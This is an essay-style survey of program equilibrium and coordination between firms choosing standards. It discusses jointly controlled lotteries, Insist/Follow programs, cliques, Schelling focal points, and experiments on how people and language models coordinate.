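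Dropping the role index makes cheating easier if the programs hash their texts separately and the program with the higher hash insists. An author can then search for a comment that gives their program an exceptionally high hash, without predicting the other text. It is safer for each program to compute two hashes, one of its own text followed by the other's and one with the order reversed, and to insist if the first is higher. The two programs then reach opposite conclusions, and a cheat again has to predict the other text.

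If both authors cheat, the odds return to about even, because each has tuned a comment against a version of the other's text that has since changed, and neither has computed the hash of the two final texts. Cheating works only against an author whose final text is predictable. An author can prevent this by including some random characters and keeping them secret until both texts are final.

If the programs flip the coin by hashing their whole texts, the secret random part has to be long. Suppose firm 2's text is predictable except for one secret random bit. Firm 1's author then needs a comment that wins against both possible versions. If the hash behaves like a series of fair coin tosses, one comment in four will do, so the search is trivial. Twenty secret bits give about a million versions, and the author could not realistically find a comment that wins against all of them. A search through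 a million comments would still turn up one that wins against about 50.2 per cent of them. In the xor lottery, a single secret bit makes the odds exactly 1/2, because each possible bit on one side wins against exactly one of the two possible bits on the other. Since the authors have to add secret random characters anyway, hashing the whole text has no advantage over combining the random parts directly, and it leaves a small opening for cheating.

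All of these lotteries rely on authors who can make a fair draw. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (2018) notes that game theorists usually assume players can randomise however they need, and studies lotteries in which players have only biased coins. In the xor lottery, a player can exploit a known bias in the other player's bit. If player 2's bit is 1 with probability 0.6, player 1 can always write 0 and win with probability 0.6. Player 1 then expects 2.6 and player 2 expects 2.4. An author with only a biased coin can avoid this by tossing it twice, starting again if the tosses agree, and otherwise using the first. Heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads, provided that the tosses are independent and the bias stays the same.

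### Random numbers from the environment

If the environment gave both programs the same random sequence, their authors would not need to toss a coin. Cooper and colleagues call this a correlated program game. In an uncorrelated game, each program receives only a private sequence. In a correlated game, the authors can submit the same fixed text every time, and none of it needs to be secret.

That simplicity depends on whoever supplies the sequence. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld suggests imagining a central party that generates the numbers and gives the same ones to every player. The firms would have to trust this party not to favour either of them or show one of them the numbers early. They would also have to be sure that both programs receive the same sequence. A jointly controlled lottery requires less trust, since each firm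 need only trust its own coin.

Shared randomness can also have drawbacks. *Dicey Games* (2026), which studies shared and private randomness in distributed systems, lists harms from unrestricted access to a shared source, including loss of privacy, biased behaviour and unintended channels of communication. In a survey of earlier work on program equilibrium, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes dependence on shared randomness as a drawback of some approaches to conditional cooperation.

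Authors can also build a shared random sequence themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each author put a random string of k bits in their program. The programs combine the strings with xor and use the result as a seed, a starting value from which a fixed procedure generates a long sequence of random-looking numbers. If the other authors draw their strings uniformly at random, no author can influence the distribution of the seed. This works for any number of players. Cooper and colleagues intend the sequence for programs that simulate one another, which need many shared numbers instead of one. A finite seed cannot supply an endless sequence of this kind, and a program that worked out where the sequence ended might exploit the final step, but they expect any gain from this to shrink towards zero as k grows.

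Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld, raised a more practical worry. The world has many public sources of randomness, and it isn't obvious which one two programs would use or how they would turn its output into a decision. Oesterheld agreed that having to coordinate on this is a drawback of the approach. The two firms could easily repeat their original dispute when choosing a source. If the numbers are already public when the authors write their programs, each author can find a source, or a way of reading it, that selects their favourite standard. Using numbers that appear only after both programs are final prevents this, but the programs still have to read the same source in the same way. If one program plays A when the number is below 1/2 and the other plays A when it is above, they will choose different standards every time.

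## The view that reading code only moves the choice

Two programmers can make different choices about any part of a shared program, from the source of its random numbers to the spacing of its lines. Sceptics therefore argue that reading code only moves the coordination problem from choosing actions to choosing programs, without solving it.

### No pure equilibrium disappears

Both matches remain equilibria when the firms submit constant programs, as Duclaux and colleagues proved, because a program that ignores its input plays the same action whatever the other firm's text is. The mixed equilibrium survives only if the programs make their draws at run time, so that neither can read the other's result. If firm 2's author instead makes the equilibrium draw in private and submits "always A" or "always B", a program that reads the text can match it and expect 2.4 instead of 1.2. Reading code can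 therefore remove the bad mixed equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which of the two matches the firms play.

In some games, reading code creates a new choice. On AXRP, Oesterheld describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either takes 1 for themselves or gives the other player 3. The base game has one equilibrium, where both take and get 1. In the program game, both players giving is also an equilibrium, worth 3 each. In another equilibrium, the first player always gives and the second gives 60 per cent of the time, threatening to stop altogether if the first submits anything else. The first player then expects 1.8 and the second 3.4. The same arrangement with the roles swapped is also an equilibrium, so the players now have to settle which of them gets the better deal.

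*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an online essay about bargaining between advanced AI systems, distinguishes two problems. Conditional commitments solve the problem of parties who agree on which outcome to aim for but are each tempted to defect, but not that of parties who disagree about which efficient outcome to aim for. Most research on program games has focused on which equilibria exist, and DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that it has largely neglected what happens when players fail to coordinate on one.

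### One text out of very many

Kalai and colleagues, whose theorem produces an enormous set of equilibria, illustrate the difficulty with an estate agent's office. The agent keeps a large, possibly infinite, stock of contracts. A buyer and a seller can each sign any of them, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. If the sale benefits both parties, a great many of these contracts are equilibria. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine the two choosing the same contract without communicating. Their remedy is cheap talk, meaning non-binding conversation, which takes place outside the commitment devices. They think the two would then be fairly likely to choose the same contract, and they note that people manage this in real transactions.

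Programs allow even more possible contracts, because texts that do the same thing can differ. Oesterheld gives the example of one author who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". These programs defect against each other because their texts differ. A text with twenty optional spaces has 2²⁰ versions, or about a million, all with the same instructions.

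The same objection came up in a discussion of Manfred's LessWrong post *kidnapping and the game of chicken*. A commenter, V_V, proposed the lottery between CliqueBot_0 and CliqueBot_1 and named its main weakness, which is that there are infinitely many such cliques and none of them cooperates with the others. A clique can't base membership on whether two programs always behave alike, because Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide this in general. It has to use a stricter test, and the obvious one is to compare the programs' texts. V_V thought that anything more elaborate would complicate the program and probably make it harder for the other author to arrive at the same test.

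### Insist and Follow

A program does not have to belong to a clique to make use of the other's code. In the battle of the sexes, consider just two programs. Insist ignores its input and always plays its own firm's favourite. Follow reads the other text and, if that text is Insist, plays the other firm's favourite. Two Followers need some further rule for dealing with each other. Suppose first that they share a fair lottery, worth 2.5 to each. The authors are then playing this game:

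| | Firm 2: Insist | Firm 2: Follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: Insist** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Firm 1: Follow** | 2, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This is a game of Chicken. The best reply to Insist is Follow, which gets 2 instead of 0, and the best reply to Follow is Insist, which gets 3 instead of 2.5. The game has two equilibria without randomising. In each, one firm insists and gets 3 while the other follows and gets 2. These payoffs are the same as in the base game, and the authors again disagree about which equilibrium to play.

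The game also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which each author submits Insist with probability x. The expected payoff is 3(1 − x) from Insist and 2x + 2.5(1 − x) from Follow. These are equal when x = 0.2. Both authors submit Insist with probability 0.2 × 0.2, so the programs miscoordinate 4 per cent of the time, and each firm's expected payoff is 2.4.

That is a large improvement on the base game's 1.2, but most of it depends on the lottery that the two Followers share. If they have no common convention and always mismatch, the bottom right cell becomes 0, 0. Insist's expected payoff is still 3(1 − x), but Follow's falls to 2x, and the two are equal at x = 0.6. Each firm's expected payoff is then 1.2 and the programs miscoordinate 52 per cent of the time, the same as when neither can read the other's code.

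Other cases lie in between. If two Followers get v each, the authors are indifferent when 3(1 − x) = 2x + v(1 − x), which gives

x = (3 − v)/(5 − v),

and each firm expects 6/(5 − v). For example, two Followers that each toss their own coin match half the time, so v is 1.25.

| When two Followers meet | Each gets | Probability of insisting | Expected payoff | Miscoordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
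| They share a fair lottery | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4% |
| Each tosses its own coin | 1.25 | 0.47 | 1.6 | 36% |
| They always mismatch | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 52% |

The probability of insisting never falls to zero, because two Followers who treat each other equally can get at most 2.5 each, while an insister gets 3 from a Follower. In that encounter, the program that ignores the other's code does better than the program that reads it. A commenter on Manfred's post recalled a similar point about Chicken, probably from a book by Steven Brams, that you can beat an opponent who reads your mind just by deciding not to swerve. By this reasoning, an author would want to submit a program so simple that even a poor reader can tell it will not give way. But if every author does this, they all crash, as was acknowledged in the same discussion.

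This can happen even when each author makes the best choice given their beliefs. In the game with the shared lottery, Insist is the better choice for an author who thinks the other will submit Follow with probability above 0.8. If both authors think so, both submit Insist and get nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct a failure of this kind between two assistants arranging a meeting.

A cleverer program can replace Follow without changing the game between the programs' authors. Let Opportunist give way to any program that always insists, but insist against any program that would give way to it, including Follow. It gets 2 from Insist, as Follow does, and 3 from Follow, as Insist does. Suppose that two Opportunists share a fair lottery worth 2.5 to each. There is then no reason to choose Follow, which does no better than Opportunist against Insist and worse against Follow and Opportunist.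 But Insist still gets 3 from Opportunist, which gives way to it. The authors are left to choose between Insist and Opportunist, with the same table of payoffs as before, so they still choose Insist with probability 0.2 and expect 2.4.

Insist and Follow work perfectly when each author can tell from something outside the game which one to submit. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure buried in one of three places with equal probability. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is at their own home. Both must go to the right place to dig it up, and they cannot talk. Without devices, they can find it at most two times in three. With devices, each player can submit a "stubborn" one, which goes to that player's home, or a "flexible" one, which goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn and to the third place if the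 other device is also flexible. If each player submits the stubborn device only when the treasure is at their own home, they always find it, because at most one player has a reason to be stubborn, and if neither has, the treasure must be at the third place. This does not carry over to the battle of the sexes, where both players always have a reason to be stubborn.

### Refusing insisters and clashing with rivals

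The fair lottery between two Followers is not an equilibrium, since either author could gain 0.5 by switching to Insist. It can be one only if the programs refuse, at least sometimes, to give way to insisters. CliqueBot_0 and CliqueBot_1 insist against every program outside their clique, which leaves a deviator with a payoff of at most 2. V_V considered this refusal to give way crucial to the stability of any clique.

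The same refusal also applies to programs that were not designed to exploit anyone. Suppose one clique plays A when the two secret bits differ and B when they are equal, and a second clique does the reverse. Both lotteries are fair, and either would give both firms 2.5. But if the two authors choose different cliques, each program finds an unfamiliar text and insists, and both firms get 0. Two Followers would not have insisted when they found an unfamiliar text, but an insister would have exploited them.

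With this fall-back, joining a clique is better than giving way only if the author is more than 80 per cent sure that the two firms' texts match. If they match with probability p, joining is worth 2.5p, while a program that gives way gets 2 from any clique that insists against outsiders. But if both authors are unsure and both give way, their programs again fail to coordinate.

A milder refusal reduces the damage. If the programs instead use Tennenholtz's minimax punishment, two rival cliques get 1.2 each when they meet. Any other outsider would get the same, so an author loses nothing by guessing. With n equally likely cliques, the authors choose the same one with probability 1/n, and each expects

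2.5/n + 1.2(1 − 1/n) = 1.2 + 1.3/n.

This is 1.85 with two cliques and 1.33 with ten. With the million versions that twenty optional spaces allow, it is almost exactly 1.2, which the firms could have had without reading any code.

Another commenter on Manfred's post, Emile, proposed a lottery that doesn't need a clique. Each program hashes both texts. If the sum of the hashes is odd, the program with the higher hash becomes the "Chosen One" and insists. If the sum is even, the program with the lower hash does. A program using this lottery applies it to every opponent without checking what kind of program it faces. If the hashes behave like coin tosses, it insists half the time, even against an opponent that always insists, so that opponent's expected payoff is only 1.5.

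Emile saw that the rule works badly with similar programs that choose the Chosen One differently, for instance by looking up a digit of pi. If two such rules are unrelated, they agree about half the time. When they disagree, either both programs consider themselves chosen and insist, or neither does and both give way. Overall, each firm's expected payoff is 1.25. This is better than the 0 from two cliques that insist and slightly better than the 1.2 from two minimax fall-backs, but half of what each firm would expect if both authors had used the same rule.

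### The pure coordination game

When neither firm minds which standard they use, an author has no reason to insist. Let the constant programs be "always Left" and "always Right", and let Follow match any constant program it meets. Against another Follower, it plays a fall-back action, which its author has set to Left or Right. The table gives player 1's payoff, and player 2 gets the same:

| | Always Left | Always Right | Follow, else Left | Follow, else Right |
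|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Left** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Always Right** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Follow, else Left** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Follow, else Right** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Follow does at least as well as a constant program against every constant program and against every Follower with the same fall-back. Two Followers fail to coordinate only when their fall-backs differ. In that case a constant program would have done better, because the other Follower would have matched it.

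If the authors have no idea what to expect, they can choose each of the four programs with probability 1/4. Every row adds up to 3, so every program has an expected payoff of 3/4 and no author gains by favouring one of them. Reading code halves the failure rate, from 1/2 in the base game's mixed equilibrium to 1/4. Half of the remaining failures come from two constant programs that differ, and half from two Followers that differ.

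If both authors submit Follow with the same fall-back, their programs match every time. Since 1 is the highest payoff in the game, nobody can gain by deviating, and the programs do not have to punish anyone to keep the arrangement stable. Unlike in the battle of the sexes, openness does not conflict with stability here, so the programs can be as tolerant of unfamiliar texts as their authors can make them, and an extra space need not matter.

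The remaining selection problem is small. The authors no longer have to pick the same text out of a million, but they still have to pick the same fall-back, either Left or Right. If both submit Follow and each tosses a coin to set the fall-back, they match half the time, as they would by tossing coins in the base game.

### When a program is easier to choose than an action

V_V drew a more hopeful conclusion from the unlimited number of cliques. Choosing between them is like choosing which side of the road to drive on, and V_V argued that this is easier than the original game because a single one-way message can settle it.

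A single message can also settle the original game. If only firm 1 can speak and it announces that it will play A, firm 2 does best to play A too. But firm 2 then gets 2 instead of 3, so it will want to speak first if it can. In the conversation Manfred imagines between two players who can both talk, each announces that it will take the better option and tells the other to back down, and they get nowhere. A message that names a fair clique gives the other side no such reason to object, because all fair lotteries are worth the same to it.

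This advantage lasts only while all the candidates are fair. A program can just as easily contain a weighted coin. If the coin lands on A 60 per cent of the time, firm 1 expects 2.6 and firm 2 expects 2.4, and a clique that uses it is as stable as the others. Once the candidates include such programs, the authors are again choosing between unequal outcomes, though the gap can be much smaller than the one between A and B.

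The problem also becomes easier when one author can read the other's program before writing. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini model write programs for two players in turn. Each time, they showed the model the other player's current code, then revised the new program based on its score. In one game, both players get 10 if they meet at either of two equally good outcomes, and both are penalized if they aim for different ones. The programs reached one of the best outcomes within a single update; whoever wrote second did not have to guess what the other player would do. Results were much less steady in a grid world where two agents had to collect each item of food together.

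Writing the programs in turn would also settle the battle of the sexes, but it would disadvantage whoever writes second. The first could write "always A", and the second, having read it, could do no better than play A. Manfred compares the first mover in such a game to a kidnapper who holds everyone's payoff hostage. If nobody has fixed the order, the firms then have to decide who writes first.

The best argument for choosing at the level of programs is that one choice can serve many games. An agreement to use standard A covers one connection, while an agreement on a text that contains a general rule, such as "list the efficient outcomes in this order and pick one with this lottery", also covers later connections that use standards that do not exist yet. An industry body that publishes one such text for a hundred firms can also spare all 4,950 pairs of firms a separate negotiation.

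For this to work, the programs must describe each new game in the same way. If one program lists A first and the other lists B first, they will choose different standards from the same lottery result. The agreement or precedent must also exist before the authors write their programs, because guessing which general program the other author will write is no easier than guessing an action. Suppose two authors face ten pure coordination games, each with two actions. If they guess separately in each game, they can expect five matches. If instead each guesses one of n general programs, and programs that differ never match, they can expect 10/n matches, which is fewer than five whenever n is more than two.

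When many firms meet repeatedly, they can also settle on a common text without an announcement. Duclaux and colleagues study program games with replicator dynamics, a model in which programs that score above average become more common. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, this process led to more cooperation when the programs could learn more about each other. The same model can be applied to two rival cliques with minimax fall-backs. If 60 per cent of firms use the first clique and 40 per cent the second, a member of the first expects 1.2 + 1.3 × 0.6 = 1.98 and a member of the second expects 1.72, so the larger clique grows until everyone uses it. In a population of Insist and Follow programs that share a fair lottery, by contrast, the process settles at 20 per cent insisters, because insisting scores higher than following below that share and lower above it.

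If two firms connect only once, before any program text has become common, they can't adopt the majority's program or rely on a message. Each program's author has to guess which program the other author would think of.

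## The view that authors can find a focal program

Thomas Schelling set out his theory of salience in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, retell his example of a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store and have no agreed meeting place. Each looks for a place that the other will also find obvious, such as the lost-and-found stand. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

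The third view applies Schelling's idea of focal points to source code. Many program texts might serve the two firms equally well, but the authors do not choose among them at random.

Schelling thought that focal points would work even when players disagree about which match is better, because "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal". *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review of later research, describes his example of two armies that halt at a prominent place without communicating. One army may end up with less territory, but it has to accept this because each side expects the other to stop there. Suppose that standard A stands out in the battle of the sexes, perhaps because it comes first in the alphabet. If both authors follow this cue, firm 2 gets 2. This is slightly more than the 1.85 each firm expects if they hold out for a fair lottery and have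 two equally plausible cliques, even with the milder minimax punishments.

### Why payoffs alone cannot choose

In the pure coordination game, suppose a rule depends only on the payoff table and chooses Left with probability p and Right with probability 1 − p. Swapping the two names for both players leaves the table unchanged, so the rule must give probability p to the action now called Left. That action was previously called Right and had probability 1 − p. Since the rule depends only on payoffs, renaming an action can't change its probability, so p = 1 − p = 1/2. Two players who follow such a rule independently match half the time, however well they reason. To match more often, they need something that distinguishes Left from Right, such as a name, a position in a list or a past event.

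With more than two options, the payoffs sometimes single one out. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, discuss an example of Schelling's with four cards. Three are worth 10 to each player and one is worth 9, but only if both players pick the same card. The players see the cards in different orders and cannot tell the tens apart. If each picks a ten, they match one time in three, for an expected payoff of about 3.3, so they do better by both picking the nine, which guarantees them 9 each.

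*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise by grouping options that a symmetry of the game could swap. An option that is alone in its group can serve as a focal point. The nine is alone, while the three tens share a group. In the pure coordination game, Left and Right share the only group. The paper also shows that if the two players find different things salient, they may have no shared focal point, even if each has a clear favourite.

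Players can also use the history of play to distinguish between options with equal payoffs. Crawford and Haller study players with identical preferences who meet repeatedly. Until they have a precedent, their ability to correlate their choices is limited because neither knows how the other will choose between equally good equilibria. With two unlabelled actions, they can only toss coins until they match, which takes two rounds on average, and then repeat the choices that worked. With three, they match after 5/3 rounds on average, because if they fail in the first round, both can move in the second to the one action that neither chose. However, *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) reports that having a uniquely optimal strategy does not guarantee that players use it.

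In repeated games, a conflict of interest can even help. Bhaskar observes that players who use early random choices to settle later rounds need a convention for doing so, and that a pure coordination game has so many possible conventions that choosing one is another coordination problem. With a slight conflict of interest, one convention is often best. Suppose the firms play the battle of the sexes twice, and exactly one firm insists in the first round. In the second round they could swap roles or keep them. If they swap, both firms get 5 in total, so neither gains more by being the one that insists first. Each insists with probability 1/2 and expects 3.1, assuming that after a failed first round they play the mixed equilibrium, worth 1.2. If they keep their roles, the firm that insisted gets 6 and the other gets 4. Both firms then insist too often in the first round, with probability 0.63,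 and expect only 2.97. Since both expect more from swapping, they can choose that convention from the payoffs alone. Two firms that connect only once cannot use such a convention, because they have no first round to refer back to.

The forum post *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes a penny game between a player and its exact copy. If they win by naming the same side, the player can choose heads because it comes first alphabetically, or for any other trivial reason, and the copy will do the same. If they win by naming opposite sides, the player can do no better than choose at random, because exact copies have no other way to break the symmetry. The two games differ only in the names of one player's actions, so the post concludes that superrational reasoning, which assumes that players who reason alike will decide alike, must treat options differently depending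 on what they are called.

Two authors who are not copies of each other have a harder task than the player in the post. A player matched with its copy can use any tie-breaker, because the copy uses the same one. If one author goes by alphabetical order and the other picks the option the documentation mentions last, they may fail to match, even though either rule would work if both used it.

### Candidate programs

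An author looking for a program that stands out might start with the shortest one that works. In the pure coordination game, this would be a single instruction that returns an action, and "return Left" is one character shorter than "return Right". To rely on this, the authors must share a programming language, a measure of length and a language for naming the actions. German also favours left, since "links" is shorter than "rechts", but the French "gauche" and "droite" both have six letters. The names of standards A and B are equally long, so "always A" and "always B" tie. Longer programs also have ties, because the shortest version of CliqueBot could call its input x or y. The authors must also have the same idea of what counts as working, because someone who wants any match, someone who wants a program equilibrium and someone who also wants equal expected payoffs are looking for three different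 programs.

Alphabetical order would break many of these ties. A program could list the efficient outcomes by name and pick the first, which here is A. The authors must then use the same names and the same sorting method, and computers sort in more than one way. If the options are versions 9 and 10 of a standard, a program that sorts them as text picks version 10, because the character 1 comes before 9, while a program that sorts them as numbers picks version 9. Many programming languages also place a capital Z before a lowercase a by default.

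Sorting does not break symmetries either. If the actions are "insist" and "yield", two programs that each take the alphabetically first action both insist and get nothing. They could instead sort pairs of actions, with player 1's action written first. Then "insist, yield" comes before "yield, insist", so player 1 would insist. This requires a role index that both programs read the same way, and it always favours player 1.

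Authors can write different programs and still coordinate if both programs play the fall-back action in the lexicographically smaller source text, the one that would come first in a dictionary. In the pure coordination game, two Followers failed to match only if their fall-backs differed. Under this rule the programs always match, and neither author has a reason to cheat, since neither cares which action is played. The authors no longer have to guess the same fall-back, but each has to write it where the other program will look for it, and both have to choose the smaller text rather than the larger. If one program plays the fall-back in the smaller text and the other plays the one in the larger, either both play their own fall-back or both play the other's, so they fail to match whenever the fall-backs differ. The rule does not suit the battle of the sexes, where authors can compete to write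 the smaller text.

A published standard library could settle most of these details. Both authors would call the same function by name, and stray spaces elsewhere in their code would not matter if the programs compared only the function they had called. Each author would have to know the library, expect the other to use it and load the same version. If version 2 reversed a tie-breaking rule, an author who had updated and one who had not would follow different conventions. The publisher would also gain some power over the outcome, since a library that picks A by default is better for firm 1 than for firm 2.

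Real authors do share many of these things. They learn from the same textbooks, write in a small number of languages and copy from the same public code. Most would therefore type the ordinary spacing, which weakens the sceptics' calculation that a text with twenty optional spaces has a million equally likely versions. How often authors would pick the same program is an empirical question, and the closest evidence comes from people choosing between labels.

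### How people choose between labels

In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested something very close to the alphabetical rule. Each of 288 students at the University of East Anglia received two pieces of paper, labelled A and B, and put one into an envelope. Each student chose only once and earned money if an anonymous partner had chosen the same letter. In some groups, matching on either letter paid both players the same. In others, player 1 earned more from matching on B and player 2 earned more from matching on A.

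They based their design on an earlier experiment with the labels X and Y, which Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) reported in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. The table gives results from both experiments. The match rate is the chance that two participants drawn at random from the same game would have chosen the same label.

| Experiment | Payoffs from a match | Chose the first letter (A or X) | Match rate |
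|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford and colleagues | $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| Crawford and colleagues | $5 and $6 | 33% of player 1s, 61% of player 2s | 46% |
| Parravano and Poulsen | £0.50 each | 85% | 75% |
| Parravano and Poulsen | £5 each | 83% | 72% |
| Parravano and Poulsen | £15 each | 98% | 96% |
| Parravano and Poulsen | £0.50 and £0.60 | 54% of player 1s, 46% of player 2s | 50% |
| Parravano and Poulsen | £5 and £6 | 50% of player 1s, 42% of player 2s | 50% |
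| Parravano and Poulsen | £15 and £18 | 46% of player 1s, 54% of player 2s | 50% |

When the payoffs were equal, the labels worked well in helping players match, especially when the most money was at stake. A payoff difference of one dollar or one pound was enough to cut the match rate to what coin tosses would achieve. Raising the stakes did not restore the match rate, even though a student who failed to match at the highest stakes gave up at least £15 over a difference of £3. This is strong evidence against Schelling's claim that the need to agree overrides the disagreement, at least for labels as plain as these.

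One explanation is that people reason differently in the two kinds of game. In team reasoning, a player looks for the rule that would serve both players best if both followed it, then does their part. This leads to A when the payoffs are equal. In level-k reasoning, a player imagines a simple opponent and plays the best reply. In the battle of the sexes, a level-0 player chooses their favourite option. A level-1 player expects this and yields, a level-2 player expects the other to yield and insists, and so on. Two players match only if one stops at an even level and the other at an odd one. If a share e of players insists, this happens with probability 2e(1 − e), which is never more than 1/2.

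Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, looked for these ways of thinking directly. They had 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg play versions of the 2008 games in teams of two. Before the team decided, each student sent their teammate a proposed choice with written reasons, which was their only chance to persuade the teammate. With equal payoffs, students often wrote about which label stood out, and many used team reasoning. With unequal payoffs, most assumed that a naive opponent would go for the higher payoff, and reasoned from there. In a game where the payoffs differed by four cents, one student thought that "for 4ct one can also give in", expected the other team to think so too, and so proposed their own team's favourite. If the other team had reasoned the same way, each team would have chosen its own favourite and they would have failed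 to coordinate.

A more striking label helps somewhat. Rojo Arjona and colleagues showed players a pie with one red slice and one to ten white ones, and paid them if they chose the same slice. The red slice stood out more when there were more white ones. With 210 participants, the share who chose red was about 20 per cent higher with eleven slices than with two, both when payoffs were equal and in games like the battle of the sexes. Conflict still made people less likely to choose red. In a second experiment, 98 people played with all four kinds of pie, and they chose red more often in almost every game. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think people who saw the value of choosing red in an obvious case then applied the idea to less obvious ones.

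Knowing the other player well does not reliably make up for the lack of a good label. Thom and colleagues had people choose between unlabelled cards like Schelling's with either a friend or a stranger. They classified 46.4 per cent of the strangers as using a team-reasoning strategy, but only 20.6 per cent of the friends. The friends may have tried to predict each other's personal choice instead. Gächter, Starmer and colleagues also found that closeness has no uniform effect (*Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant in solving pure coordination problems*, 2021).

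A focal program is more plausible as a way for the two firms' authors to pick one fair lottery from several than as a way to pick a winner. Choosing between two fair cliques resembles the games with equal payoffs, in which between 76 and 98 per cent of people chose the salient letter. A label of similar strength would put the authors near or above the 80 per cent confidence needed to join a clique that insists against outsiders. Choosing between "always A" and "always B" resembles the games with unequal payoffs, in which the letters did not help people coordinate. However, the students had only two options, while an author has to think of the candidates first.

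### How language models choose

Authors increasingly use language models to write code, so what stands out to a model may matter as much as what stands out to a person. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models, mostly from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss families. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, each with about 50 people, and asked each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. Depending on the instructions, a model had to pick an option it liked, guess what a partner would pick, or try to choose the same option as a partner.

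Their main measure multiplies the chance that two randomly chosen answers agree by the number of options. Random answers score about 1, and complete agreement on a question with five options scores 5. When told to coordinate, the Llama models scored 2.24 on the Amsterdam questions and the Qwen models 1.92, compared with 1.85 for people. On the Nottingham questions, the Llama models scored 2.50, the Qwen models 2.14 and people 2.18. The models' scores pool answers within one family. When Aharon and colleagues mixed the families, people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

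The models often failed on questions that people found easy. Asked to coordinate on one of five prizes, people mostly chose "win money" and would have matched about 87 per cent of the time. The models most often chose "win chocolate" and matched about 54 per cent of the time. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. On a question about days and times, people converged on Saturday night, but the models split between two answers. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as people from Nottingham, they nearly always chose Saturday night too.

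More reasoning did not help. With its reasoning set to high, GPT-oss-120B often wrote elaborate arguments and then chose the first option in the list, assuming another model would do the same. This convention would work if both players saw the options in the same order, but the experimenters had shuffled them. An author who tells a program to take the first efficient outcome it finds runs the same risk, because the other program may search in a different order.

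Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with a conflict of interest. Two players sit at different places on a board and assign each of several discs to one player or the other. If they agree, the player they named gets the value of the disc; otherwise, both lose a fifth of it. When both players claimed every disc, their combined score was −41.6. Pairs of people scored 51.5, and a GPT-oss model paired with the recorded choices of people scored about 61. The simple rule of giving each disc to the nearest player scored between 66 and 76. Conflict did less damage here than in the experiments with letters, perhaps because distance gives each player some of the discs, whereas the letter A favors one player.

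In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment posted online, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 each answered 75 short, open-ended prompts and earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. Average scores per prompt ranged from 1.64 for Gemini to 1.84 for GPT-5, out of a possible four. All five models chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. They did less well on prompts where each model could have its own idea of the obvious answer, such as a request to name an AI model, to which Grok answered "Grok".

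### Matching without thinking about the other player

One commenter on the post objected that the models were not really coordinating, because they had similar training and might have given the same answers anyway. The experimenter replied with an extract from Claude's reasoning, in which Claude looked for the answer that other models would converge on and used the term "Schelling point", which was not in the prompt. The experimenter also agreed that it would be useful to compare these answers with those of models that did not know they were supposed to match.

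Aharon and colleagues' three sets of instructions allow that comparison. Models told only to pick an option had no reason to think about anyone else. The table gives the agreement scores for that instruction and for the instruction to coordinate.

| | Told to pick | Told to coordinate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| Llama models, Amsterdam | 2.02 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
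| Qwen models, Amsterdam | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.15 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 2.18 | 0.98 |
| Llama models, Nottingham | 2.21 | 2.50 | 0.29 |
| Qwen models, Nottingham | 1.99 | 2.14 | 0.15 |

People agreed barely more often than chance when they chose for themselves, so nearly all of their agreement when coordinating came from trying to match. The models agreed almost as much when they weren't asked to. On the question about prizes, they agreed slightly more when told to pick than when told to coordinate. Part of the models' agreement is a model agreeing with itself, since each model answered every question many times and each person answered once. Claude's reasoning shows that a model can think about the other player, but the scores suggest that this changes models' answers much less than people's.

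This may not matter if both firms' authors use the same model, because two similar models can match without reasoning about each other, as the copies in the penny game do. It matters when the authors differ. When Aharon and colleagues combined answers from people and GPT-oss-120B, the agreement score under the instruction to coordinate was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 on the Nottingham ones. An author who asks a model for the obvious program may therefore get one that people and other models would not choose.

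### Programs written by language models

Choosing a word is much simpler than choosing a program that will read another program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand strategic code. They showed the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly about 88 per cent of the time with the comments and the programs' descriptive names removed, and 84 per cent of the time with every name in the code scrambled.

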